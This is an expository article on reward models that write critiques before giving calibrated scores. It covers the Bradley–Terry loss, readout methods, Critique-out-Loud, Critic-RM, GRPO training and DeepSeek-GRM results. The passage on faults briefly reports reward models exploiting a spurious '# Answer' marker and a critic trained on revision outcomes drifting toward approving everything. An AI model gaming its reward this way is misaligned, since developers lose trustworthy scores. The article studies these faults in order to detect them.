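# Reward models that write critiques and give calibrated scores

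## What a critiquing reward model does

A reward model scores the outputs of another model, usually a language model. Developers use the scores to train that model or to choose among its answers. Most reward models return only a number. A critiquing reward model first writes a critique, a short text on the strengths and faults of the output, and then gives its score. Developers also want the score to be calibrated, so that, for example, about 80% of the answers that score 0.8 are correct.

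*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) includes an example with a critique, a verdict and a score. In a school arithmetic problem, Tim replaces a $60 cable package with streaming. He pays $10 a month for Netflix, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost $10 each but are 20% cheaper as a bundle. The task is to calculate how much he saves. A language model answered $42 because it priced the bundle at 80% of $10, as if $10 covered both services. The bundle actually costs $16, so Tim saves $34. The reward model checked the answer step by step and marked the third step incorrect, explaining that the two services cost $20 before the discount and $16 after it. It ended with the verdict "No" and gave the answer a score of 0.0015, where 1 would mean certainly correct. A second reward model, which was trained on the same collection of problems but wrote no critique, gave the $42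 answer a score of 0.999.

### Learning from comparisons

A short program can check the final number in an arithmetic problem, but most of what people ask of language models has no answer key. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for an engaging story, where pace and plot matter and no rule can verify either. Someone has to judge such answers, and developers usually collect human judgments as comparisons. Wang and colleagues showed annotators two answers to the same prompt and asked which was better, by how much, and why, in a sentence or two. Three to five people judged each pair. The team kept the three judgments that agreed best and discarded the pair if even those were far apart, which left 40,476 comparisons.

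People cannot compare everything a language model writes during its training, so a reward model learns to predict their preferences and is used in their place. In reinforcement learning, the language model under training (the policy) writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the policy towards answers with higher scores. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes how, as training changes the policy, its answers drift away from the reward model's training data, so the reward model has to extrapolate.

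In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N answers to the same prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. This doesn't change the policy. Zhang and colleagues used their critiquing model to select among answers by Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, which raised the share of grade-school maths problems solved from 73% to 93.4%.

The usual route from comparisons to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the standard form. It assumes that the chance of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, s(A) and s(B):

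P(A preferred to B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ, the sigmoid, turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For each pair in the data, training then minimises the loss

−ln σ(s(chosen) − s(rejected))

Suppose the chosen answer scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model gives the human choice a probability of σ(0.8), or 0.69, and the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Training raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's, and pushes harder on pairs the model ranks in the wrong order.

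The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 0.69. Because both answers in a pair belong to one prompt, a model could add 100 to every score on one prompt and subtract 50 from every score on the next without changing its loss. Bradley–Terry scores therefore have no natural zero and, strictly, can't be compared across prompts.

A reward model's raw score can greatly overstate the chance that an answer is correct when it is converted to a probability. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports that passing the raw score of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained on 26 million preference pairs, through the sigmoid gave 0.90 where the true rate was 0.47. The same model is first in the ranking published by Malik and colleagues, with 84.1 points out of 100. It is very good at picking the better answer, but its developers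 never trained it to state probabilities.

### From critique to score

After the reward model writes a critique, the system extracts a numerical score from the model. The method it uses is called the readout, and three kinds are common.

One way to produce the score is with a trained reward head, a small extra layer that turns the language model's internal state into a number. In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024), the model writes its critique, and the head then computes a reward from the prompt, the answer and the critique together. A head can output any real number, so it can express very fine differences, and developers can train it directly on the Bradley–Terry loss. But the number has no unit. Two answers to a question about a video game scored 0.0170 and −0.0215, and a reader can tell from these scores that the first is better but very little else.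 In a later design, *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026), the model writes an evaluation and a mark out of 10, and a head computes the reward from the internal state just before the mark, so the reward used in training is a separate number from the mark a person sees.

The model can also write the score as text. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the model gives each answer a whole number from 1 to 10. Such a score is easy to read, but ten values produce ties, and a program has to find the number in the text. *RMGAP* (2026) enters a 5 if three attempts to find one fail. To get finer grades, the DeepSeek team samples several critiques of the same answer and adds up the scores. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics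 Verification* (2026) needs only one pass, because it uses the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible digits. If the model assigns 0.4 to "3" and 0.6 to "4", the score is 3.6, which reflects uncertainty that a written "4" would not show.

The third readout is the probability of a verdict token (a token is a word or piece of a word). After the critique, Zhang and colleagues ask the model whether the answer is correct and use the probability it assigns to "Yes" as the score. The score lies between 0 and 1, but nothing in the method guarantees that it equals the chance of the answer being correct. It suits tasks with right answers but can't express degrees of quality, since an elegant proof and a clumsy one both deserve a 1 if both are valid. It also depends on which critique the model happened to write, so Zhang and colleagues average the score over 32 critiques. In a second example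 of theirs, a solution makes an algebra error that puts a line's intercept at −23/2 instead of −13. The average score was 0.438, which is just below one half and so correctly marks the solution as wrong, but presumably some of the critiques missed the error.

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared all three kinds of readout on the same small model, Qwen3-1.7B, without a critique. The model had to decide whether an answer to a science question met one stated criterion, and the reference labels came from GPT-4o. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, written verdicts reached 0.443, token probabilities 0.449 and a trained head 0.835. Some of that gap comes from training, because the head had learned from GPT-4o's labels and the other two readouts had not. Fine-tuning on such labels raised the written verdicts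 to 0.708, still well below the head's 0.835. With an 8-billion-parameter model and no fine-tuning, the figures were 0.609, 0.756 and 0.864, in the same order. Small models, at least, seem to hold information about an answer's quality that is missing from their written verdicts.

A head, a written number and a token probability can each score one answer by itself, which is pointwise judging. These scores are easy to turn into a comparison. In pairwise judging, the model compares two answers to the same prompt and outputs "A is better" or "B is better". This matches how people supplied the data, but it cannot be used on a single answer. A single comparison also gives neither answer a score, so it does not show whether both are excellent or both are wrong. The order of the answers can affect the verdict, so *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) runs every comparison in both orders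 and counts it as an error if the verdict flips.

### Why a critique, and why a calibrated number

A reward model without a critique has to do all its judging in one pass through the network. Writing a critique lets a model work in steps, as when the model in the cable example recomputed the price of the bundle. The measured gains are modest. The best critiquing models that Wang and colleagues trained reached 84.2% on one benchmark and 75.1% on another, against 82.4% and 73.7% for their best models without critiques, but used more than 100 times the computation per judgment. Some of the gain may also come from a different base model, because the team failed to train a critiquing model from the same base as the others and switched to one built for reasoning.

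A critique also gives people something to check. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) changed one word in a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat, so that it illustrated quantum "entanglement" instead of "superposition". A reward model without critiques scored the correct version 4.48 and the false one 4.47. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that is a 50.2% preference for the correct version, which counts as a right verdict but is barely better than a coin toss. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward Auditor* that counting correct verdicts hides such narrow margins. A longer version of the false sentence scored 4.66, higher than the correct one. These three scores don't show whether the model detected the wrong word but gave more weight to length, or missed the error entirely. A critique could show this, provided the score really depends on the critique.

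The third use is revision. The policy can use the remark about the price of the bundle to fix its answer of $42, while the score of 0.0015 only shows that the answer is wrong. For *HelpSteer3* (2025), annotators wrote feedback on answers and then edited the answers accordingly, and the researchers trained one model to write such feedback and another to make the edits. The drawback is that some training algorithms need a number and cannot use text without further processing, as Wu (2025) notes in *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of the field.

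And a list of remarks, even true ones, does not fix the number. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, had 21 language models compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and level of detail. Leaving out two models that the order of the answers swayed badly, pairs of models that picked different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. In one case, 19 models split 8 to 11 over which home-workout plan was better, though all 19 marked the same plan as the more specific. They differed in how much weight each attribute got. (On whether the final answer was correct, agreement between models with different winners fell to 66.0%, so they do not only differ in their priorities.)

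Calibration makes scores comparable across prompts. A developer who wants to know which kinds of question the policy handles badly has to compare a score on a legal question with a score on an algebra problem, and Bradley–Terry scores don't support that. If both scores are calibrated probabilities, 0.8 means an 80% chance that the answer is correct in either case. For tasks with no single correct answer, such as writing stories, a calibrated score matches the average rating people would give.

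A calibrated score also indicates how likely an answer is to be right, which helps people decide which answers to check. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) defines, for a given prompt, the probability that an answer with score r will pass a final check. If the score is calibrated on that prompt, this probability is r. A company could then accept answers at 0.95 unread, expecting about 50 errors in every thousand, and send everything between 0.2 and 0.8 to a human reviewer. With an uncalibrated score, the same thresholds are arbitrary until someone has checked enough answers to learn how often answers with each score pass.

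### Four separate properties

A critiquing reward model can get four things right: the verdict can be accurate, the score calibrated, the critique true (its statements about the answer are correct) and the critique faithful (it states the considerations that produced the score). None of them guarantees another. In each of these invented cases one fails and the other three hold:

- Verdict: the model accepts an answer at 0.6, and its critique correctly names the one step that it could not confirm and that held the score down. The answer is wrong, as four in ten answers at 0.6 should be.
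- Calibration: every verdict is right, for true reasons that do produce the score, but all correct answers get 0.6 and all wrong ones 0.4.
- Truth: the model rejects the $42 answer with a suitably low score because, according to its critique, the bundle costs $15. The score does rest on that claim, and the claim is false.
- Faithfulness: the critique rightly points out the missed "each" and the low score is right too, but the model had matched $42 to a known wrong answer and would have given the same score after any critique.

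In practice, a model's score may not follow from its critique. Ankner and colleagues show their model scoring two solutions to the problem of finding the smallest number that is one less than twice its reciprocal, which is −2. The model correctly scored a solution that reached −2 above one that reached −1, but its critique of the second called −1 the only valid solution. The critique is false, and it accepts the answer that got the lower score, so it is unclear what the score was based on. Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek met a related problem when they generated training examples. If they told the model in advance which answer was best, it sometimes cut the critique short and went to the verdict, especially on reasoning tasks.

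### Benchmarks and data

Most published results on these models come from a few test sets. RewardBench (2024) pairs a better and a worse answer to each of 2,985 prompts on chat, safety and reasoning. By May 2025 the top models scored above 95% on it, leaving little room to measure improvement. Its successor, RewardBench 2, offers four answers per prompt, so guessing scores 25%, and models score about 20 points lower on it. RM-Bench tests whether models catch subtle errors like the one about Schrödinger's cat. It writes each answer in a short, a long and a formatted style to check whether models prefer a longer or better-formatted wrong answer to a plain correct one. JudgeBench has 350 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, all by GPT-4o, to hard questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. HelpSteer3 is a collection of human-annotated data, with comparisons in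 one part and feedback and edits in another.

The four test sets grade only a model's verdicts, so a model loses no points for a false critique. Only one small part of RewardBench 2 tests calibration, by penalising a model for strongly preferring "red" to "green" as the name of a colour in the rainbow. The HelpSteer3 annotators wrote down the reasons for their comparisons, so researchers can check a model's critique against those reasons.

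## Supervised training of the critique and the score

The most direct way to teach a reward model to write critiques is to collect example critiques and train the model to predict them token by token. The model still has to learn to score from comparisons. The design that trains one model to do both goes back to Critique-out-Loud, which Ankner and colleagues published in August 2024.

### The Critique-out-Loud procedure

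Ankner and colleagues took prompts from two public collections and had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each. A much larger model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, picked the better answer and then wrote a critique of both, so it stood in for human annotators twice. Its instructions asked for step-by-step feedback on the good and bad parts of the answer and forbade a numerical mark. Training then takes three steps:

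1. Fine-tune a base language model on the 405B model's critiques. It sees a prompt and an answer and learns to predict the critique.
2. Have the fine-tuned model write its own critique of every answer in the training set, and replace the 405B model's critiques with these.
3. Attach a reward head and train the head and the language model together on the new data.

Take one pair with prompt x, chosen answer y⁺, rejected answer y⁻, and the model's critiques c⁺ and c⁻. The loss in step 3 is

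L = −ln σ(s(x, y⁺, c⁺) − s(x, y⁻, c⁻)) − λ · [ln p(c⁺ | x, y⁺) + ln p(c⁻ | x, y⁻)]

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, except that each score s also depends on a critique. The second is the text loss. The probability that the model writes the critique c is p(c | x, y), which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The constant λ sets the weight of the text loss. The team tried 0.75, 1 and 1.25, and found that 1.25 worked best for their smaller model and 0.75 for their larger one.

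Training includes the text loss because the head and the critique writer share nearly all their weights. With the ranking loss alone, changes to those weights could improve the ranking but ruin the critiques, which the model needs whenever it scores an answer. Ankner and colleagues also wanted to keep the model from overfitting to the scores. The model learns little new from the text loss at this stage, since the critiques are its own samples. The gradient of the text loss is zero on average at the start of step 3. Only after the ranking loss has changed how the model writes does the text loss push it back toward its earlier way of writing.

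The team trained versions of Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and compared each with an ordinary reward model. On RewardBench, the critiquing models were more accurate by 4.65 points (8B) and 5.84 points (70B). The gains were smaller when the models had to select answers. For each of the 500 demanding user requests in ArenaHard, each reward model chose among 16 answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the chosen answer was compared with one by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Critiques raised the win rate by 1.84 points (8B) and 0.89 points (70B). The 405B model again acted as judge. Both kinds of reward model had been trained on its verdicts, but only the critiquing models had also been trained on its reasons, so part of this small gain could come from matching the judge's preferences more closely.

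Here too, the score gap can be small even when the verdict is correct. The paper reports scores for four pairs, all ranked correctly. The gaps range from 0.015 to 0.051, which correspond to preference probabilities of 50.4% to 51.3% under the Bradley–Terry formula.

### Why the head needs the model's own critiques

Step 2 improves the reward model even though it discards the better critiques. Ankner and colleagues tested this by training a second set of models that skipped the replacement and learned from the 405B model's critiques throughout. Without the replacement, RewardBench accuracy was 5.60 points lower for the 8B model and 3.03 lower for the 70B model, and the best-of-16 win rate was 3.31 and 1.56 points lower. Subtracting these losses from the gains above puts the 8B model about one point below an ordinary reward model, which writes no critiques, on RewardBench, and puts both sizes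 below an ordinary reward model in best-of-16 selection.

The cause is a mismatch between training and use. A head trained on the 405B model's critiques, which are mostly accurate, learns to give them a lot of weight. In use, it gives the same weight to critiques by an 8B model, which misses errors and invents others. A head trained on the 8B model's critiques learns how often they mislead. This would also explain why the larger model lost less, since its critiques are presumably closer to the 405B model's. The experiment doesn't isolate the head completely, because the models that skipped step 2 also had different targets for the text loss.

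### Where the critiques come from

Developers can get critiques from a stronger model, human reviewers, or the reward model itself. The effect of critique quality is easiest to see in a simpler design, where an outside model writes the critiques in both training and use, and the reward model only reads them. Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, trained reward models this way on 5,000 human comparisons, with six critique writers. For most of the writers, they also measured how well the critiques matched GPT-4's reference critiques, on a scale where 1 is full agreement. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning pairs for two starting models: Llama 2 7B, a plain base model, and Command R, which had already had extensive preference training.

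| Critique writer | Match with GPT-4's critiques | Accuracy from Llama 2 7B | Accuracy from Command R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.5% | 90.3% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.55 | 43.1% | 74.5% |
| Command R | 0.63 | 58.8% | 87.9% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.62 | 66.5% | 84.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.64 | 66.8% | 84.3% |
| Command R+ | 0.64 | 69.9% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | reference | 75.0% | 87.1% |

For the weak starting model, good critiques raised accuracy by 20 points and bad ones lowered it by 11. For the strong one, critiques from every writer, including GPT-4 Turbo, lowered accuracy on reasoning. GPT-4 Turbo's critiques did raise its accuracy on the trick questions in RewardBench's "Chat Hard" category, from 73.9% to 82.5%. Critiques from others seem to offer little benefit to a model that already judges well, and they may make it less accurate.

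Ye and colleagues also estimate that one comparison with high-quality critiques is worth about 40 without critiques. They base this on a model trained on 5,000 comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques, which did better than one trained on 200,000 comparisons without critiques. With critiques by Command R+, each comparison was worth about 18 without critiques (5,000 against 90,000), but the advantage had mostly disappeared by 200,000 comparisons. The multiplier also depends on a weak baseline. With only 5,000 comparisons and no critiques, the reward model built on Llama 2 7B was right on 20% of the easy chat pairs, far worse than guessing.

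Human critiques turned out to be poor examples for a model to imitate, although in an early trial a small number of them gave Ye and colleagues slightly higher accuracy than GPT-4 Turbo's critiques did. In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a critiquing reward model for answers about images and videos. More than 50 annotators spent two months scoring and ranking answers and noting their reasons. A single question with long answers took over eight minutes on average, and the resulting notes were accurate but terse.

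The team tested four arrangements on 170 pairs. A model trained only to score picked the better answer 75% of the time. Training it to write the annotators' notes as well raised accuracy to 79%, with a large gain on long answers but losses on multiple-choice and short ones. The team then had GPT-4o expand each note into a critique, with strict instructions to add nothing speculative, and accuracy rose to 85%. With only 170 pairs, the rise from 75% to 79% could be chance, but the rise to 85% is less likely to be.

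In the fourth arrangement, the trained model received the human notes at scoring time in place of its own critiques, and accuracy reached 93%. So terse notes work well as something to read and badly as something to imitate. An annotator who spends eight minutes comparing an image with four answers may write down only the conclusion. A model that learns to produce that one line gets no practice in the checking that led to it, and has few tokens in which to do any checking of its own. (The 93% is also flattering, since the people who wrote the notes had ranked those same answers.)

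Unlike Critique-out-Loud, Zhang, Yu and colleagues trained the head on the reference critiques, to avoid the noise in the model's early attempts. They report no comparison with the alternative. The gap between 85% and 93% could come from the mismatch described above, from weaker critiques, or from both.

A developer whose model is already the strongest available cannot use a stronger one to write training critiques. *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces Critic-RM, a method from Meta in which the reward model supplies its own examples. The starting model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, writes ten critiques of every answer, each with a score from 1 to 10. The method drops any pair in which the chosen answer's average score is not higher than the rejected answer's. The same model then refines the remaining critiques,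 either by summarising the ten into new ones, which should average out individual mistakes, or by scoring the critiques themselves and keeping the best two.

The paper derives its joint loss by treating the critique as a hidden step between answer and preference. The probability of the human choice is then a sum over all the critiques the model might write. Nobody can compute that sum, but a standard inequality bounds the loss from above by two terms: the ranking loss given the model's critiques, and a penalty for writing critiques unlike ideal ones. The filtered critiques stand in for the ideal ones, and after a further change to the penalty, which the team made to keep training stable, it becomes ordinary imitation of the filtered text. The result has the same two parts as the Critique-out-Loud loss, with a weight w that changes during training:

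L = w · L(text) + (1 − w) · L(ranking)

In the first pass through the data w is 1, so the model only learns to write critiques. In the second pass w falls steadily from 1 to 0.1, so that the ranking loss eventually dominates. The schedule is used because critique writing improves with repeated passes over varied examples, whereas reward models tend to overfit after one pass. Constant weights and the reverse order both gave lower accuracy.

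On RewardBench, Critic-RM scored 89.6% with summarised critiques and 90.5% with the best two, against 86.4% for an ordinary reward model trained on the same comparisons. The paper reports these as relative gains of 3.7% to 4.7%, which equal 3.2 and 4.1 percentage points. Critic-RM also needed only a tenth of the labelled data to overtake the ordinary model. Yu and colleagues retrained Critique-out-Loud on their data, and it scored 87.6%, a gain of 1.2 points compared with the 5.84 reported in the original paper. Their ordinary model was much stronger, at 86.4% against roughly 77% in the original experiment. This fits the pattern in the table above, where critiques add less when the model already judges well without them.

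The Critic-RM filter tests only whether the marks agree with the human choice, so false critiques pass if their marks favor the response that people chose. The filter also removes the pairs on which the model disagrees with people. Some of these have bad labels, but others are the hard cases the model had most to learn from. Even so, the filtered critiques did better than the alternatives on a separate test of whether critiques correctly identify right and wrong solutions. Critic-RM's F1 score, which combines missed errors and false alarms, was about 88, compared with 82 for the retrained Critique-out-Loud model and 81 for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct without further training.

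### What later systems kept

These reward models are still usually trained on critiques by a stronger model. *Think More, Hallucinate Less* (2025), a paper on reducing false statements by language models, trained 7B and 8B reward models on 38,000 filtered critiques and scores from GPT-4. They beat versions trained only to give scores. Both versions write the score as a number instead of using a head. Written scores, like written verdicts, had become a common choice by the time of Wu's survey in May 2025. However, the 2026 design described earlier, which has a written mark out of 10 and a separate reward, still has a head.

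Later work has also kept filtering critiques, with stricter tests. *Critique-RL* (2025) avoided commercial models and took its first critiques from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. It filtered the critiques by whether the revised answer was correct, a test that is harder to pass by luck than agreement with a mark.

Yang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Reward Modeling*, kept the joint loss and dropped the critique. Their reward model judges edited images. GPT-5 wrote 200,000 critiques for its training, and the loss gives 0.7 of the weight to the text and 0.3 to the ranking. But the head reads only the images and the editing instruction, so the model scores without writing a word. The team varied the training text and measured accuracy on a benchmark of image edits:

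- ranking loss alone: 79.2%
- short captions of the images: 82.3%
- critiques by GPT-5: 85.1%
- critiques GPT-5 wrote without seeing the original score: 84.0%
- the same critiques, shuffled so that each belonged to a different example: 68.3%

Training on text that fits the example therefore improves a scoring head even if its input never includes such text. Yang and colleagues think that predicting critiques makes the network represent more of what matters in an image, and they found that its internal states spread over about twice as many dimensions. Critique-out-Loud trains on critiques and also uses one as input when scoring. Its experiments don't separate the two effects, so some of its gain may come from training on critiques rather than from reasoning before the score.

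Writing a critique at scoring time also seems to help. Ye and colleagues asked Command R+, with no reward-model training, to score answers out of 10. It picked the better answer on 6.7% of reasoning pairs when it gave only scores, and on 36.9% when it wrote critiques first. Both figures are low because the model often gave the two answers the same score, which counts as an error. The critiques helped mostly by breaking those ties.

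By late 2026, imitation had moved to a supporting role. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 12,000 comparisons with human critiques, from HelpSteer3, and 48,000 with only a verdict. Fine-tuning a reward model on the human critiques is one of its baselines. In its proposed method, which gave the best results on seven benchmarks, the reward model learns by reinforcement learning, and the human critiques help train a second model that checks the reward model's critiques during training. A strong model, Qwen3.7-Max, first turns the human critiques into lists of key points, much as GPT-4o expanded the MM-RLHF notes. The checker also trains on critiques written by the reward model it will later check, for the same reason that Critique-out-Loud has a second step. Reinforcement learning already trains the reward model on its own critiques, which mostly removes the mismatch that lowered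 Critique-out-Loud's results by up to 5.60 points.

### Three faults and how to check for them

A model trained to imitate critiques can learn what they look like without learning to examine the answer. Yu and colleagues give an example with the prompt "Describe a time when you had to make a difficult decision." The better answer describes a decision about a construction deadline, while the other describes how a team tracked down a software bug, which doesn't answer the question. The Critique-out-Loud model they retrained wrote that the first answer lacked depth and that the second could be more concise, comments that could apply to many answers. It scored the better answer 0.46 and the worse one 0.66. Critic-RM recognized that the second answer was off topic and gave scores of 0.97 and 0.07. However, it also described the first answer as free of inconsistencies, when that answer contradicts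 itself by having the manager extend the deadline so that the project will finish on time.

Shuffling critiques exposes generic ones. A reader can match a specific critique to its answer among several answers to the same prompt, and swapping it for another critique makes the results worse, as happened when Yang and colleagues shuffled GPT-5's critiques. A second check is to have a model revise the answer using the critique. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) defines a critique's utility this way, by collecting several revisions and judging each against the original answer. It makes sense to compare these revisions with ones made without the critique, since a capable model may improve an answer without any help.

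Other critiques find fault with everything. Seven of the eight critiques that Ankner and colleagues print contain the phrase "could benefit from", and in all eight the model asks for something more. In one, the 8B model criticizes a correct solution, −2, for not explaining negative numbers. The 70B model wrote that the opening equation of the same solution was "not entirely accurate" and then gave the same equation as the correction. It made the same empty objection to the wrong solution. The habit probably comes from the training critiques, since the 405B model was instructed to identify missing information in every answer.

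To measure this, a developer can run the model on answers known to be correct and count how many critiques allege an error. The test also needs wrong answers, because a model that approves of everything would otherwise pass. When *Critique-RL* rewarded its model only for the results of revision, the model drifted toward approving everything and encouraged the answering model to leave its answers unchanged. It is best to report the two error rates separately, because F1 can hide a high rate of false objections. On a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, a model that objects to all of them gets a respectable-looking F1 of 0.67, since it catches every error and is right half the time it objects.

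The third fault is a head that ignores the critique. The head also receives the prompt and the answer, so nothing forces it to use the critique. In the *MM-RLHF* results, accuracy on safety questions was 69% with no critique, 66% with the model's own critiques and 69% with human notes, so the text seems to have made no difference there, though there are only about 30 safety pairs. On short-answer questions, human notes raised accuracy from 71% to 100%. A simple check is to keep the answer fixed, replace its critique with one that makes the opposite claim about a decisive point, and see whether the score changes. The replacement has to be specific, because swapping one generic critique for another would leave the score unchanged even if the head used the critique.

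Another useful test is to change the answer in ways that shouldn't matter. In the case described earlier, the 70B Critique-out-Loud model called the wrong solution, −1, correct but still scored it below the right one. Its critique also complained about a stray "# Answer" at the end, which may explain the lower score. Yu and colleagues found that in RewardBench's maths pairs the rejected solutions, all by GPT-4, end with this marker, while the chosen ones, mostly written by people, do not. A reward head could rank such pairs by the marker alone. When the team gave both solutions the same ending, the accuracy of their ordinary reward model fell from 80.3% to 76.9%, while that of Critic-RM with summarised critiques fell only from 83.7% to 83.0%.

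## Reinforcement learning from correct verdicts

A reward model that learns by imitation needs critiques to copy, but a method that spread in 2025 needs only labels. The reward model writes its own reasoning and critique, then gives scores or a verdict. It receives a reward if the result matches a known label, such as which of two answers people preferred. Training then makes the text that led to correct results more likely. This is called outcome-only training because the reward depends only on the final scores or verdict, and the critique itself is not graded.

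Labels are much easier to obtain than critiques, because developers can reuse any collection of human comparisons or build pairs in which one answer is worse by design. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, built 22,000 such pairs. For 17,000 requests from real chatbot conversations, a language model altered the request and answered the altered version, and that answer served as the worse answer to the original. For 5,000 maths problems, the worse answer was one with the wrong final result.

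### How GRPO turns verdicts into training

The main systems of 2025 all use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 to train language models on maths. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO instead uses the average reward of several attempts at the same input, as Wu explains. Here the model being trained is the reward model, and its attempts are judgments.

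Suppose the reward model compares two answers to the cable problem, $34 and $42. It writes eight judgments, and six of them pick $34. A right verdict earns +1 and a wrong one −1, so the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.866. Each judgment then gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean) / standard deviation

For a right judgment this is (1 − 0.5) / 0.866, or +0.58, and for a wrong one it is (−1 − 0.5) / 0.866, or −1.73. Across the six right judgments and two wrong ones, these values sum to zero.

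Every token in a judgment receives that judgment's advantage A. Let ρ be the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote the judgment. Training maximises the average, over all tokens and judgments, of

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A) − β · KL

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, raising the probability of a token in a correct judgment by more than 20% doesn't increase the objective any further, which prevents large jumps. KL measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of a frozen copy, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this difference. GRPO averages over the tokens of each judgment first, so a long judgment counts as much as a short one.

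If only two of the eight judgments had been right, each of those two would have received an advantage of +1.73. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek therefore removed examples that a smaller model judged correctly three times out of three.

All six correct judgments get the same advantage of +0.58, regardless of their critiques. One critique may give the correct price for the streaming bundle, $16. Another may give $15, calculate a saving of $35, and favor the answer of $34 because it is closer to $35. A third may only praise the layout. GRPO makes the false statement about $15 more likely along with the correct verdict.

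The case for training only on outcomes is that, over many comparisons, sound critiques should lead to correct verdicts more often than unsound ones and so receive more reward. But the signal is weak when the choice is between two answers, because a guess is right half the time. The reward also depends only on the verdict, so the critiques can get worse while the verdicts improve.

### DeepSeek-GRM

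Liu and colleagues built DeepSeek-GRM on Google's Gemma-2-27B. For each query, the model writes a list of weighted principles, a critique of each answer based on those principles, and a score from 1 to 10 for each answer. Liu and colleagues call this pointwise because every answer gets its own score, but the model normally receives all the answers together and can compare them.

The team trained the model to write principles because an early experiment showed that good ones improved accuracy. The experiment used the trick questions in RewardBench's Chat Hard category. When GPT-4o wrote its own principles before judging, its accuracy hardly changed (76.1% without them, 75.9% with them). The team then kept only the principles that had led to correct scores, and accuracy rose to 77.8%. Gemma-2-27B scored 59.1% without principles, 64.0% with unfiltered ones and 68.0% with filtered ones.

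A rejection step before reinforcement learning teaches the model the format. DeepSeek-V2.5, a larger model, wrote three judgments for each query. The team discarded judgments with wrong results and dropped any query on which all three were right, as too easy. For some queries, the team also put the right answer in the prompt as a hint. It then fine-tuned the model on the remaining 186,000 examples and about 1.07 million general instruction examples.

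The next stage was GRPO on 237,000 labelled examples, with four judgments per group. A judgment receives +1 if it scores the answer labelled best strictly higher than every other answer. When there is only one answer, to a question with a known solution, the judgment receives +1 if its score equals the label, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. All other judgments receive −1, including those with a tie for first place.

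Three sampled judgments in the paper show the effect of this rule. The task is to write a JavaScript function that computes a number sequence, and one of the two answers wrongly adds an extra term at every odd position. The first judgment attributes a mistake to both functions and gives each an 8, a tie that would receive a reward of −1. The other two identify only one function as wrong and score the correct one higher, 9 to 5 and 10 to 7, so each would receive +1. The rule doesn't require the scores to follow from the criteria the model writes. The 10-to-7 judgment sets out correctness, readability, edge cases and efficiency as its criteria, but then lists marks for instruction adherence, usefulness, detail and relevance.

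Liu and colleagues did not reward correct formatting and relied on a large KL penalty (β = 0.08) to preserve it. With smaller penalties, the model tended to collapse on a few categories, such as ordinary chat.

For comparison, the team trained other designs on the same base model, using as much of the same data as each design allowed. Two of the test sets come from Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). One contains people's votes between chatbot answers, and the other pairs correct answers with incorrect ones. Another test set, RMB, covers judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness.

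| Model, all from Gemma-2-27B | RewardBench | PPE votes | PPE correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry head, no critique | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| Pairwise head, no critique | 87.1 | 65.8 | 64.8 | 58.2 | 69.0 |
| Critique-out-Loud | 82.0 | 67.1 | 62.4 | 63.4 | 68.7 |
| Written pairwise verdict, same training stages | 83.4 | 64.2 | 58.8 | 64.8 | 67.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, rejection step only | 84.5 | 64.1 | 59.6 | 67.0 | 68.8 |
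| DeepSeek-GRM | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |

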